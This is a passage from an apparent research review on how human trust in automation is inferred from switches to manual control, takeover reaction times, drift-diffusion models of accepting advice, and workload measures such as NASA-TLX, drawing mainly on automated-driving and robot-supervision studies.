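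Some switches to manual control involve no decision about the automation. In most cars, pressing the brake cancels cruise control, so a driver who stops at a red light turns it off without thinking. A useful log therefore has to include what triggered each change, such as a button, a pedal, a request or a fault.

### Trust minus self-confidence

Like use over a whole session, a voluntary switch depends on how the driver's trust in the car compares with her confidence in her own driving. In 1994, Lee and Moray found that operators' use of automatic control depended on their trust in the automation minus their confidence in their own manual control. Gao and Lee (2006) built a model around this finding in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*. They note that earlier use of the automation and personal bias also affected the choice in the 1994 study,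 and that use followed an S-shaped curve as the difference between trust and self-confidence changed. Operators tended to use only automatic control when trust was greater than self-confidence and only manual control when it was smaller. They seldom used the automation for just part of a trial.

Gao and Lee's simulated operators followed a similar curve. When their trust equalled their self-confidence, they had a 61 per cent chance of using the automation, because the simulation included a bias towards automation. The chance was 88 per cent when trust exceeded self-confidence by 0.3 (on a scale where full capability is 1) and 97 per cent when the gap was 0.6 (calculated from the published curve). The first rise of 0.3 added 27 percentage points and the second only 9. A driver whose trust is far above her self-confidence can therefore lose a lot of that trust and still be unlikely to switch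 to manual control.

Three experiments in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) support the idea that the difference between trust and self-confidence matters. In the first, people managing a simulated warehouse used the automation more if they had higher trust and lower self-confidence. Making the task harder changed neither their self-confidence nor how much they used the automation, which is consistent with Lee and Moray's account. In the second, people had to detect hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and automation use differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In the third, changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence affected automation use, but so did perceived workload, so a switch to manual control can also reflect how demanding the task feels.

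### A model with two thresholds

Gao and Lee treat the choice as a preference that builds up over time. Preference is trust minus self-confidence, so a positive value favours the automation. At each update,

preference = (1 − s) × previous preference + s × (believed automation capability − believed manual capability) + noise

or, in symbols,

P(n) = (1 − s) × P(n − 1) + s × [B_A(n) − B_M(n)] + ε(n)

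The number s, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight new beliefs get. The noise term, ε, covers everything else that changes trust or self-confidence, such as wandering attention. The person switches to manual control only when P falls below −θ, and returns to the automation only when P rises above θ. Between these thresholds, she stays in her current mode.

The table follows a driver whose lane-keeping fails on a stretch of worn road and then recovers. It uses Gao and Lee's values for s (0.5) and θ (0.27) and invented values for the beliefs, and it leaves out the noise.

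| Update | Believed capability of the car | Believed capability of the driver | Preference | Who steers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.40 | Car |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.00 | Car |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.20 | Car |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.30 | Driver |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | Driver |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.23 | Driver |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.31 | Car |

At the first update, for example, P is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.5) = 0. The driver's belief about the car falls sharply at once, but she doesn't take over until the third update. Because of inertia, she leaves the car in control at update 2 although she would rather steer, and keeps steering at update 5 although she would rather hand over. The current mode is therefore a poor guide to her current preference, and she switches some time after she changes her mind.

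The preferences would be the same if her belief about the car had fallen only to 0.5 while her belief about her own ability rose to 0.9. Her trust would have fallen much further in the first case, but researchers can't distinguish the two from a log of switches. They need ratings of both trust and self-confidence.

Gao and Lee tested the model on data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant. Faults in either the automatic or the manual controls grew larger over ten trials. In the four versions of the experiment, the model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in how much operators used the automation. Gao and Lee chose some of the model's settings to fit these same data, so the percentages somewhat overstate its accuracy.

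Gao and Lee's checks on individual settings are more informative. In the version of the model that fitted best (79 per cent), removing the thresholds cut the fit to 6 per cent, because the simulated operators kept switching between modes and real operators rarely did. But when Gao and Lee set s to 1, so that preference no longer depended on its past values, the fit was still 77 per cent. The data are therefore strong evidence for something like a threshold, but weak evidence that preference changes gradually. Beliefs in the model also lag behind events, which may have made up for some of the lost inertia. The model's values for trust correlated with operators' average ratings at between 0.73 and 0.90, so its predictions extend beyond switching.

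### When people can't see what they have turned off

The driver in the table went back to lane-keeping quickly because she could tell that it had recovered. That would be possible if the dashboard still showed whether the system could find the lane markings. People can judge the performance of many kinds of automation only while using them. Gao and Lee give the example of a photocopier's automatic sorter.

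In Gao and Lee's model, a person who can't see how the automation is performing drifts slowly back towards her initial belief about it. They set this drift at 2 per cent of the remaining gap per update, so the driver in the table would need about 90 updates to return to lane-keeping instead of three. They suggest that this difference may explain why trust and use recovered quickly after failures in some experiments and not in others.

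Someone who stays in manual control for a long time may not have had a chance to learn that the automation has improved. Researchers could test this by showing some participants, while the automation is off, what it would do if it were on. If those participants returned to it much sooner than the others, lack of information would explain long stays in manual control better than lasting distrust would.

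### Instant reliance

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues propose a running score that responds to each switch, called instant reliance. It equals 1 whenever the automation is engaged. After a switch to manual control, it is

instant reliance = length of the last period of use / time since that period began

Suppose a driver uses lane-keeping from 300 to 450 seconds. At 500 seconds her score is 150/200, or 0.75, and at 600 seconds it is 150/300, or 0.5. If she turns the system on again, the score immediately returns to 1.

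After 450 seconds, only the elapsed time changes in the formula. The score would follow the same curve if the driver had lost all trust at the moment of the switch, or if she had wanted to steer for a while and trusted the car as much as ever. The curve is therefore not evidence that trust faded after a bad experience, although it looks that way on a graph.

The speed of the decline depends on how long she used the automation beforehand. Suppose a second driver turned lane-keeping on at 440 seconds, and both drivers turned it off at 450, when the same lorry cut in front of them. Ten seconds later, the first driver's score would be 0.94 and the second's would be 0.50. Trust probably doesn't always fade more slowly after longer use, and no one could establish from the log that it does.

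Instant reliance can move in the opposite direction to preference. In the table above, the driver's preference for the automation rose from −0.30 to 0.23 while she was steering, but her instant reliance would have kept falling. To test whether the score follows trust, researchers could ask for trust ratings at several intervals after a switch and compare people who had used the automation for long and short periods. Until that is done, it is safer to treat the score as a summary of how recently, and for how long, someone last used the automation.

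### Inferring trust from interventions

A different approach is to work out which levels of trust would make the observed switches likely. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes one such model, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), which Xu developed with Gregory Dudek. It estimates the trust of a person who supervises a robot and occasionally takes over. The model treats trust as a hidden number between 0 and 1 and assigns a probability to each possible value.

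OPTIMo divides the interaction into short time windows. In each window, it first shifts the estimate of trust according to how well the robot has been performing. It then adjusts the estimate according to whether the person intervened, using the formula

probability of intervening = S(bias + a × trust + b × change in trust + c × external cause)

where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. The bias represents a person's general tendency to step in. An external cause is a reason to intervene that has nothing to do with trust, such as a new target for the robot to follow. The model estimates the bias and the weights a, b and c separately for each person.

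How strongly an intervention suggests low trust depends on what else was happening. Suppose, to simplify, that a supervisor's trust is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.3, her bias is 1, a is −5 and the other terms are zero. The probability that she intervenes is then about 5 per cent at the higher level of trust and 38 per cent at the lower. If she intervenes, the probability that her trust is low rises from 50 to 89 per cent, whereas if she doesn't, it falls only to 40 per cent. Now suppose the robot has just received a new target, which adds 4 to the sum. She would probably intervene at either level of trust, so her intervention raises the probability of low trust only from 50 to 57 per cent.

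OPTIMo can also revise its earlier estimates of trust after a session ends. If someone intervenes at 60 seconds, for example, the model raises the probability that their trust was already low at 50 seconds. This partly corrects for people's delay in acting.

To collect data for the model, Xu asked 21 robotics researchers to supervise a simulated drone as it followed roads, forest paths and coastlines. They could steer it with a gamepad, press buttons to report that their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and rate their trust after each session of about a minute. Their ratings were strongly related to the share of a session in which they intervened, and much less so to the share in which the drone failed to detect a boundary. Xu reports that trained versions of OPTIMo predicted people's ratings more accurately than several earlier models.

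Each participant went through the same scenarios twice. They intervened about as often the second time, but their trust ratings differed significantly, so the record of interventions alone would not have shown the change. The scoring may also have influenced when participants intervened, since they earned points at only a tenth of the normal rate while steering.

OPTIMo is trained on ratings as well as behaviour, so the ratings provide a check on whether its hidden number is trust. *When To Seek Help* (2024) infers a hidden state from behaviour alone and finds that most people are more likely to intervene when this state is low, especially in complex tasks. Without ratings, it is harder to know that the state is trust, because a general reluctance to hand over control, or several minutes of tiredness, could produce similar runs of interventions.

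### What is at stake

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that OPTIMo has no term for risk. But the stakes can affect whether people intervene. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a robot that clears a table holding three plastic bottles and a wine glass. If the robot reaches for the glass first, people with low initial trust tend to stop it. A robot that takes trust into account moves the bottles first to build trust. Researchers who compared interventions between these two robots without considering the order of the objects could mistake a difference in stakes for a difference in starting trust.

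*Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) compared two models of when drivers take over, one using only the type of incident on the road and the other also using the driver's trust. The model that included trust predicted takeovers better, and it predicted that they would be less likely as trust rose. Because takeovers also depend on the incident, researchers who use them to measure trust have to compare drivers facing the same incident.

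Rewards and penalties can also reverse a decision without any change in trust. In *Probabilistic risk uncertainty assessment for driver over-trust and under-trust*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people video clips of an automated car approaching a hazard. In each of 240 trials, participants had six seconds to press a button for "trust" or "distrust", and then saw whether the car succeeded. If they chose "trust", they gained 10 points if the car succeeded and lost 10 if it failed. If they chose "distrust", they gained 5 points if the car failed and nothing if it succeeded.

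With these payoffs, a participant who wants the most points should trust the car whenever she thinks its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If a failure lost her 20 points instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 71 per cent. A participant who thought the car had a 65 per cent chance would then switch from "trust" to "distrust", even though her opinion of the car had not changed. The stakes change in a similar way for real drivers when a child is in the back seat or the road runs beside a cliff.

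Ding and colleagues call it over-trust whenever a participant chose to trust the car and it then failed. But always trusting a car that succeeds 70 per cent of the time is sensible under these payoffs, and three in ten of those decisions would still count as over-trust. To judge calibration, researchers should compare the decision with the car's chance of success when the person made it, and not with what happened next. (The participants also never had to steer, so their answers show what people choose when taking over requires no effort.)

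### Other reasons for taking over

Even when a driver switches voluntarily and nothing unusual is at stake, her reason may have little to do with trust. The table lists some possible reasons and what a researcher could record to identify them.

| Reason for the switch | Likely change in trust | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The automation has become less dependable in her eyes | Falls | Trust ratings shortly before and after |
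| She has become more confident in her own driving | None | Ratings of self-confidence |
| She is bored | None | A brief question about the reason, asked after the drive |
| She wants to keep up her skills | None | Manual driving on easy roads, at fairly regular intervals |
| A rule forbids automation on this stretch | None | A map of where the rule applies |
| She knows the automation can't handle this stretch | None | Separate tests of the automation there |

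The last row is especially easy to misread because the driver would act the same way if she had just lost trust. In another experiment by Xu, people supervised a robot after being warned that it could follow a road but could not handle a change of route by itself. Their trust rose slightly on average when it failed at a junction for this reason, but fell when it failed without an apparent cause. A supervisor who takes over at the junction is showing well-calibrated trust, and a system that treated her action as lost trust might become needlessly cautious.

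Asking people why they switched would help, although they may invent a reason afterwards. Researchers can also make the automation less reliable on some randomly chosen trials, while keeping the road, the rules and the penalties the same. Boredom and practice should affect both sets of trials equally, so any increase in switches on the less reliable trials would come from the automation's performance. The increase could still reflect perceived risk as well as trust.

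### People who never switch

Suppose two drivers leave lane-keeping on for a whole journey. One never considers turning it off, while the other nearly takes over at every bend, but the car always recovers just in time. Their usage records are identical, even though in Gao and Lee's model the second driver's preference could have fallen to −0.26 several times without crossing the threshold of −0.27 for switching to manual control.

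OPTIMo doesn't solve this problem. It can treat a long period without interventions as evidence of high trust, but only if we already know how the person's interventions depend on trust. We can't learn this from the behaviour of someone who has never intervened, because either high trust or a strong reluctance to interfere would explain the record.

The mode a session starts in also matters. In the pasteurisation experiment, every trial began under automatic control, so an operator who did nothing counted as choosing the automation. If half the trials had begun under manual control, an operator who never touched the switch would have used automation only in the other half, and researchers could have seen that he was accepting the default.

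Researchers can record near-switches, such as a driver moving her hands towards the wheel, to help tell the two drivers apart. They can also make the journey more demanding in small steps and compare the points at which the drivers take over. A driver who holds out longer might have more trust in the car, less confidence in her own driving or a higher threshold for changing anything.

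## What do reaction times to unexpected events show?

A driver who never turns lane-keeping off still has to act when it fails, and researchers can time her response. They usually expect a driver who trusts the system more to respond more slowly, because she watches the road less closely. When automation only gives advice, they expect a person who trusts it more to respond faster, because she should accept the advice quickly. A reaction time is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the person was responding to.

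### How researchers stage an event

*Conduite complètement automatisée* (Payre, 2015) describes a typical simulator experiment, whose main results also appeared in the journal article *Fully Automated Driving* (2015). Sixty-nine drivers travelled at 130 km/h on a simulated motorway in a car that steered, braked and overtook by itself. Late in the drive, an alarm sounded and a message announced a system failure. The car stopped steering and gradually slowed down, but nothing explicitly told the driver to take over. Payre measured the time from the alarm to the driver's first movement of the steering wheel, accelerator or brake.

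A staged event must require a response if it is to give a reaction time for every driver. Earlier in the same drive, another car pulled out while the automated car was overtaking. The automated car could brake in time by itself, and only six of the 69 drivers took over, so the other 63 had no reaction time. Whether drivers took over was also unrelated to their trust.

Comparisons of reaction times can depend on when timing starts. Drivers in Payre's experiment also made two planned takeovers, in which one message said that the automated zone was about to end and another, five seconds later, asked them to take control. They took 8.7 seconds on average the first time and 6.8 the second, compared with 4.3 seconds after the failure. Payre suggests that drivers improved partly by taking over before the messages had finished, which implies that timing started with the first message. If so, they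 took control about 3.7 and 1.8 seconds after the request, sooner than after the failure.

Researchers also differ on which action marks the end of the reaction time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that some researchers accept any input, while others require the driver to turn the wheel by 2 degrees or press the brake 10 per cent of the way. Resting a foot lightly on the brake would therefore count as a response under the first rule but not the second.

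A driver's reaction time includes the time she takes to notice the event, understand it, decide what to do and move. For example, she might look up after 0.8 seconds, have her hands on the wheel after 1.9 and turn it after 2.6. Another driver might look up just as soon but need an extra second to put down a phone. Eye trackers and cameras can time these steps separately, which helps because trust is more likely to affect when a driver notices a problem than how fast her arms move.

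The table shows three kinds of response that researchers time. Kohn and colleagues use "response time" for events such as alarms and "decision time" for choices such as whether to follow a recommendation.

| What researchers time | Clock starts | Clock stops | Usual reading of a slow response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a failure | When the automation fails or a hazard appears | First steering or pedal input | High trust |
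| Takeover on request | When the car asks the driver to take over | First steering or pedal input | High trust, or simply no need to hurry |
| Decision about advice | When the advice appears | The person accepts or rejects it | Low trust |

### Does trust slow the response to a failure?

Suppose a car's lane-keeping fails silently while the driver is reading and looking up at regular intervals. If she looks up every 4 seconds, she will notice the failure after 2 seconds on average. If she trusts the car more and looks up every 10 seconds, she will notice after 5 seconds on average. An alarm would remove most of this difference, because she would hear it at once however often she looked up. We should therefore expect trust to affect responses to silent failures more than responses to alarms.

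Payre nevertheless found a strong relationship between trust and response time after an alarm, but only in one of two groups. Before the main drive, half the participants had a simple practice session with one takeover, and the other half had a more elaborate one with more takeovers and overtaking. In the simple-practice group, trust correlated with emergency response time at 0.63. Each additional point of trust on the seven-point scale went with a response about 0.9 seconds slower (calculated from the published figures). A car at 130 km/h travels 32 metres in that time. In the elaborate-practice group, the correlation was −0.08. Payre concludes that better practice can protect drivers from the effects of too much trust.

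The difference between the groups is probably real, but the strength of the correlation is very uncertain. With about 30 drivers in the simple-practice group, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.8. Drivers also rated their trust after the drive, so the failure may have influenced their ratings. A driver who waited calmly while the car slowed down and saw nothing bad happen might have trusted it more as a result. One of the six trust items measured drivers' confidence in their own ability to take over, not their trust in the car.

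A stronger design changes people's trust before the event. Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) gave 40 drivers introductory information meant either to raise or to lower their trust in an automated car. During a 17-minute motorway drive, each driver met one obstacle that the car could not avoid by itself. Drivers given the information meant to raise trust took control an average of 1.15 seconds later than the others. Six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did. If the groups were equal in size, the probability of all six collisions falling in the same group by chance was only about 2 per cent.

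This experiment also suggests how trust caused the delay. Drivers with promoted trust spent less time looking at the road and more time on a side task. Zhang and colleagues excluded the experiment from their meta-analysis because the obstacle was visible three seconds before the car asked for a takeover, so nobody could tell whether a driver was responding to the obstacle or to the request. For research on trust, however, the early view of the obstacle is useful because drivers who were watching the road could start responding early, so differences in attention could affect their reaction times.

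Slow responses alone are weaker evidence of trust. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a simulator study at Macquarie University in Australia. People in automated mode rated their awareness of the situation higher than people driving manually did. But they travelled further before reacting, both to hazards they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and to surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. The lead researcher, George Nasser, attributes the lapse in attention partly to growing trust. He may be right, but people who aren't steering also have less to keep their attention on the road, however little they trust the car. Walker and colleagues note that researchers often interpret slow or inadequate responses to failures as overtrust. This interpretation is a guess unless the researchers also measure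 trust separately.

### Drivers who never respond

The most trusting drivers may not respond at all, in which case they have no reaction time. Zhang and colleagues found that studies left drivers who didn't respond out of their averages. Suppose eight of ten drivers take over after three seconds and two never do. The average for those who responded is three seconds, the same as if all ten had taken over after three seconds. A change that made drivers more complacent could even lower the average, if the slowest responders stopped responding at all.

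Researchers should therefore report both how many people missed the event and how fast the others reacted. They can also use survival analysis, a set of statistical methods that would count the two missing drivers as having taken at least eight seconds.

Kohn and colleagues note that some researchers measure complacency by the share of failures a person detects. But if automation is highly reliable, a realistic session contains few failures. Someone who would notice 60 per cent of failures in the long run can score only 0 or 100 per cent when there is just one. Missing a failure also doesn't prove that she trusted the automation too much. If failures are very rare and she has other important work, checking only occasionally may be a sensible use of her time, even though she will sometimes miss one.

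### Urgency, distraction and age

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from their 129 studies. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Trust was not among the 18 characteristics they coded, but their results show how large the other influences are. The table gives average differences from studies that compared two conditions directly.

| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
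|---|---|
| Long rather than short time available | 1.35 s slower |
| Handheld device rather than none | 1.33 s slower |
| Traffic rather than none | 0.49 s slower |
| Hands-free visual task rather than no task | 0.29 s slower |
| Takeover that drivers could anticipate | 0.54 s faster |
| Second takeover rather than first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration rather than a visual request alone | 1.41 s faster |

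Several of these differences are about as large as the 1.15 seconds that Körber and colleagues found when they manipulated trust. A researcher who compared times from two experiments could easily mistake a difference in urgency or equipment for a difference in trust. The direction of some influences is also unsettled. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links heavier traffic to shorter rather than longer takeover times.

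Reaction times depend on urgency because people don't always respond as fast as they can. In a statistical model by Zhang and colleagues, the typical takeover took 2.15 seconds when a collision was imminent and 3.43 seconds when there was no foreseeable danger or at least 15 seconds to spare. They explain this by separating a driver's ability to respond quickly from her motivation to do so. Drivers with more time may check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking control, so a slow takeover in a relaxed situation may reflect only good driving habits.

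A fast reaction doesn't necessarily show vigilance, because people can trade accuracy for speed. Some studies in the meta-analysis found that drivers under time pressure or high workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. If one driver grabs the wheel after a second and swerves into the next lane, while another checks her mirror and steers smoothly after two, the first has the faster reaction time. To avoid mistaking panic for vigilance, researchers can also record how hard drivers brake and how close they come to a collision.

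Distraction is harder to deal with because it can be a result of trust. In the experiment by Körber and colleagues, drivers who reported higher trust spent more time looking at the side task. A researcher who compares only equally distracted drivers therefore removes part of the effect she wants to measure, but if she ignores distraction, she may attribute to trust a delay caused by an interesting video. It helps to give all drivers the same task, let them choose when to look away from it, and analyse their glances as well as their response times. The handheld device in the table raises a different problem, since much of its effect probably comes from the time drivers take to put it down, which slows them regardless of how much they trust the car.

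Age had no consistent effect on takeover times, even though some studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70. This is surprising because older people tend to have slower simple reactions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate by being more cautious and less absorbed in other tasks. Older and younger drivers could therefore have equal takeover times but trust the car differently, because the older drivers' greater wariness might offset their slower movements.

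*Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018) supports much of this with data from 753 takeovers. The time available, traffic density and whether the driver had already been through a takeover strongly influenced performance. Age and side tasks explained only a small part of it.

### How long people take to accept or reject advice

Decision times should be short when a person trusts an aid enough not to check its advice. In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf had people learn patterns with advice from two AI partners that alternated every ten rounds, one more reliable than the other. People took longer to reject advice than to accept it, especially when it came from the more reliable partner. They were slowest when the researchers both put them under stress and offered them money for good performance.

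This result fits the idea that people need time to overrule an adviser they trust. It also shows that the meaning of a slow decision depends on whether the person accepts or rejects the advice. A long pause before rejecting advice may indicate more trust than an immediate rejection, whereas a long pause before accepting it suggests doubt. An average reaction time that combines acceptances and rejections could therefore hide a large change in trust.

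The amount of work a decision requires also matters. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants gathered information step by step to identify a hostile ship. They took 15.85 steps on average with an automated aid and 20.01 without one, and were more accurate with the aid. Participants who took more steps tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.47). A person who decides quickly with an aid may trust it, may have learned what she needed sooner, or may care less about being right.

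Analysing only correct decisions, as *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* does, avoids mixing careful answers with careless ones, but it also discards every case in which someone accepted bad advice. If overtrust makes people accept bad advice too quickly, the discarded decision times are the ones that would show it.

### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model uses people's choices together with the full spread of their decision times. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts between two boundaries, one for each answer, and fluctuates until it reaches one of them. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, a review of such models in traffic research, describe its main parts:

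- Drift is the average speed and direction in which the evidence moves, so it is large when the evidence clearly favours one answer.
- The decision boundary is how much evidence a person needs before committing, and represents caution.
- The starting point represents an initial leaning, because a total that starts nearer one boundary needs less evidence to reach it.
- Non-decision time covers everything else, such as seeing the stimulus and moving a hand.

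In symbols, the evidence D changes over each brief moment dt by

dD = v dt + σ dW

where v is the drift and σ dW is random noise. The noise explains why the same person can take different times, or give different answers, in identical situations.

Suppose a person is deciding whether to accept good advice. The evidence starts at 0, and she accepts if it reaches a and rejects if it reaches −a. With σ set to 1, standard results for this model are

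probability of accepting = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 towards 1 as av increases. The table starts with a drift of 1, a boundary of 1 and a non-decision time of 0.3 seconds, and then changes one of them at a time.

| Change | Drift | Boundary | Non-decision time | Average total time | Advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
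| None | 1 | 1 | 0.30 s | 1.06 s | 88% |
| Weaker evidence for the advice | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 s | 1.22 s | 73% |
| More caution | 1 | 1.14 | 0.30 s | 1.22 s | 91% |
| Slower hand movement | 1 | 1 | 0.46 s | 1.22 s | 88% |

Each change slows the average response by the same 0.16 seconds, so a researcher couldn't tell the three cases apart from the averages alone. Acceptance rates help to identify weaker evidence. More caution and slower movement produce similar acceptance rates but different spreads of response times. Slower movement delays every response equally, whereas more caution delays the slow responses most. Someone whose starting point is shifted towards accepting will tend to accept quickly and reject slowly.

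The model doesn't represent trust directly. A person who trusts an aid might start closer to accepting its advice, need less evidence before accepting it, or treat the advice itself as strong evidence. The help people need may differ in each case. Someone who leans towards acceptance before seeing any evidence might benefit from forming her own opinion first, while someone who gives bad advice too much weight might need to learn when the aid tends to fail.

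The parts also don't separate perfectly in practice. In *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, telling people to be fast instead of accurate lowered the estimated boundary from 1.63 to 1.29, as expected if the boundary represents caution. But estimated non-decision time also fell slightly, from 349 to 306 milliseconds. People may have both moved faster and decided with less evidence, or the model may have assigned some of the effect to the wrong parameter.

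### Choosing between an AI and a person

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, applied the model directly to trust. They gave 102 Colombian university students 30 imaginary situations in which someone needed guidance, some about facts and others about personal relationships. Students moved a slider left towards an AI chatbot or right towards a human adviser, and the researchers recorded the choice and how long it took.

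Negative drift in this study means the evidence favoured the AI. The average drift was −1.26 for factual situations and 0.70 for social ones, so students tended to choose the AI for facts and people for social matters. The boundary was somewhat lower for factual situations (2.94) than for social ones (3.37), which suggests slightly less caution. The starting point was 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas conclude that the preferences came mainly from how evidence built up, not from an initial bias towards either adviser.

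The difference in drift is clear, but the study provides little evidence against a difference in bias. The published equations allow drift and boundary to vary between situations but use the same starting point in every situation, so fitting the model could not have revealed that students leaned towards the AI for facts and towards people for social matters. Because the AI was always on the left, a preference for one side of the screen would also look like a preference for one adviser.

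Estimated non-decision time was about 2.4 seconds, compared with about a third of a second in the experiment on speed and accuracy. Reading the situation and moving the slider probably took up much of that time. The equations use a single average non-decision time for all situations, so if the social situations took longer to read, the extra reading time could have wrongly raised the model's estimate of caution for those situations.

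The researchers also report that drift correlated with slider positions at 0.74 on average within each student, which they treat as evidence that drift measures trust from moment to moment. However, the choices they used to estimate drift came from the same slider, and they compared every student's answers with the same 30 drift values, one for each situation. The correlation therefore shows that students largely agreed about which situations suited an AI, but it is little evidence of changes in one student's trust. A better test would compare drift with a different measure, such as whether students followed an AI's advice when real money was at stake.

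Other researchers have applied similar models to advice from working systems. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* is one example. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* describes another, a model by Strickland and colleagues of how automated advice affects decisions about whether aircraft will come too close together. Tasks like these suit the method because each person can make many similar decisions, which the model needs to estimate the spread of that person's reaction times.

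Takeovers after a failure are much less suitable. There is often only one reasonable response, so researchers have to use a version with a single boundary, which predicts when a driver acts but not what she chooses. Bontje and colleagues explain that in this version, researchers can't distinguish a shifted starting point from a changed boundary. The effect of trust might also appear in the non-decision time, because a driver who isn't looking at the road can't start collecting evidence from it. Bontje and colleagues left takeovers from automation out of their review. Among the 28 publications on ordinary traffic that they included, most of those that estimated the model's settings pooled data across participants, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about individual drivers.

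### One surprise per person

A single reaction time is a noisy measure of a person. A driver may happen to be looking at the mirror when the automation fails, or she may have just put her hand on the wheel. Suppose that one event has a measurement reliability of 0.3, so that only 30 per cent of the variance between drivers reflects lasting differences between them. If n events are equivalent, the reliability of their average is

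n × 0.3 / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.3)

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability of a single measurement. It predicts a reliability of 0.46 for reaction times averaged over two events and 0.63 for four. Reaching 0.8 would take ten events.

Low reliability makes real relationships harder to detect. If the true correlation between trust and response time were 0.5, and the reliability were 0.8 for the trust questionnaire and 0.3 for the response time to a single event, a study with one event would find a correlation of about 0.24 on average. A study of 60 drivers would have about an even chance of detecting it. With the same reliabilities, even a perfect relationship would produce an average correlation of only 0.5 in an experiment like Payre's. Payre found a correlation of 0.63, which suggests that the response times to his single event had a reliability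 above 0.3, that the small sample exaggerated the relationship, or both.

When an experiment stages several events, drivers learn to expect them. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues compared, drivers took over about a second faster the second time than the first. Suppose a trusting driver takes 5 seconds to respond to the first failure and 3 seconds to each of the next three, because she is now watching for them, while a wary driver takes 3.5 seconds every time. Both average 3.5 seconds, although they differed by 1.5 seconds on the first failure. The average may well be more reliable than a single reaction time, but it measures how drivers respond when they know that the automation is likely to fail.

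To find out whether a new warning or a different introduction to the automation changes trust, researchers can stage one unexpected event per person and recruit more people, since the noise in individual reaction times averages out within each group. To measure one driver's trust, they need many observations of her that don't lead her to expect the event. Glances at the road before the event are a promising source, because an eye tracker can record hundreds of them in a drive without the automation failing.

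## How is workload measured, and what does it say about trust?

A driver who is slow to notice that her lane-keeping has failed may trust it, or she may be busy looking for her exit in heavy traffic. To tell these explanations apart, researchers measure workload, the mental demand a task places on a person relative to that person's capacity. The same roundabout can therefore impose a high workload on a learner and a low one on a taxi driver. Neither workload nor trust is a reliable measure of the other, because although they often change together, they can do so for several different reasons, and sometimes only one of them changes.

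### Four ways to measure workload

The best-known measure is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10 per cent of the 2024 papers at CHI, a large conference on human–computer interaction, used it. After finishing a task, people rate six things:

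- Mental demand is how much thinking and looking the task required.
- Physical demand is how much bodily effort it required.
- Temporal demand is how rushed they felt.
- Performance is how well they think they did, with a high score meaning badly.
- Effort is how hard they had to work to do that well.
- Frustration is how irritated or stressed they felt.

Each scale has 21 steps, which researchers often score from 0 to 100. Suppose a driver's ratings, in the order above, are 80, 20, 70, 40, 60 and 30. Their average, called the raw score, is 50. In the original method, she also chooses from each of the 15 possible pairs of scales the one that contributed more to her workload. If she chooses mental demand five times, temporal demand four times, effort three times, performance twice, frustration once and physical demand never, weighting her ratings by these counts gives a score of 970/15, or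 about 65. Many researchers now skip the pairs and report the raw score, as in *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, where people rated both workload and trust after each block of work with a robot.

Frustration and performance ratings can change with the automation even when mental demand stays the same. A car that keeps drifting out of its lane will probably leave its driver more irritated and less pleased with the result. Reporting the six NASA-TLX ratings separately therefore helps when comparing good and bad automation.

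NASA-TLX is a slow measure because people usually complete it only at the end of a task. Kohn and colleagues cite an experiment in which using its six scales repeatedly during a task raised workload itself by 18 per cent. They also report that a single question measured workload just as well. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 US Army aviators gave brief ratings of this kind when prompted on screen during a simulated flight task.

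Another method is to add a small second task and measure how well people do it. In a detection response task, a light or vibration comes on every few seconds, and the person presses a button as soon as they notice it. If the main task, such as driving, takes up most of their attention, they will respond late or miss some signals. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, describes a plan to use this task with people who monitor highly reliable automated aircraft. The task suits that setting because such automation may not fail once in a whole session, leaving researchers few other responses to time.

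Bodily signals can be measured without asking the person anything. Pupils widen with mental effort, and the time between heartbeats tends to vary less under stress or high workload. The table compares how quickly each measure can register a change, using typical times.

| Measure | How soon it can register a change | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | At the end of a task or block, often after 10 minutes or more | Memory, and how well the task went |
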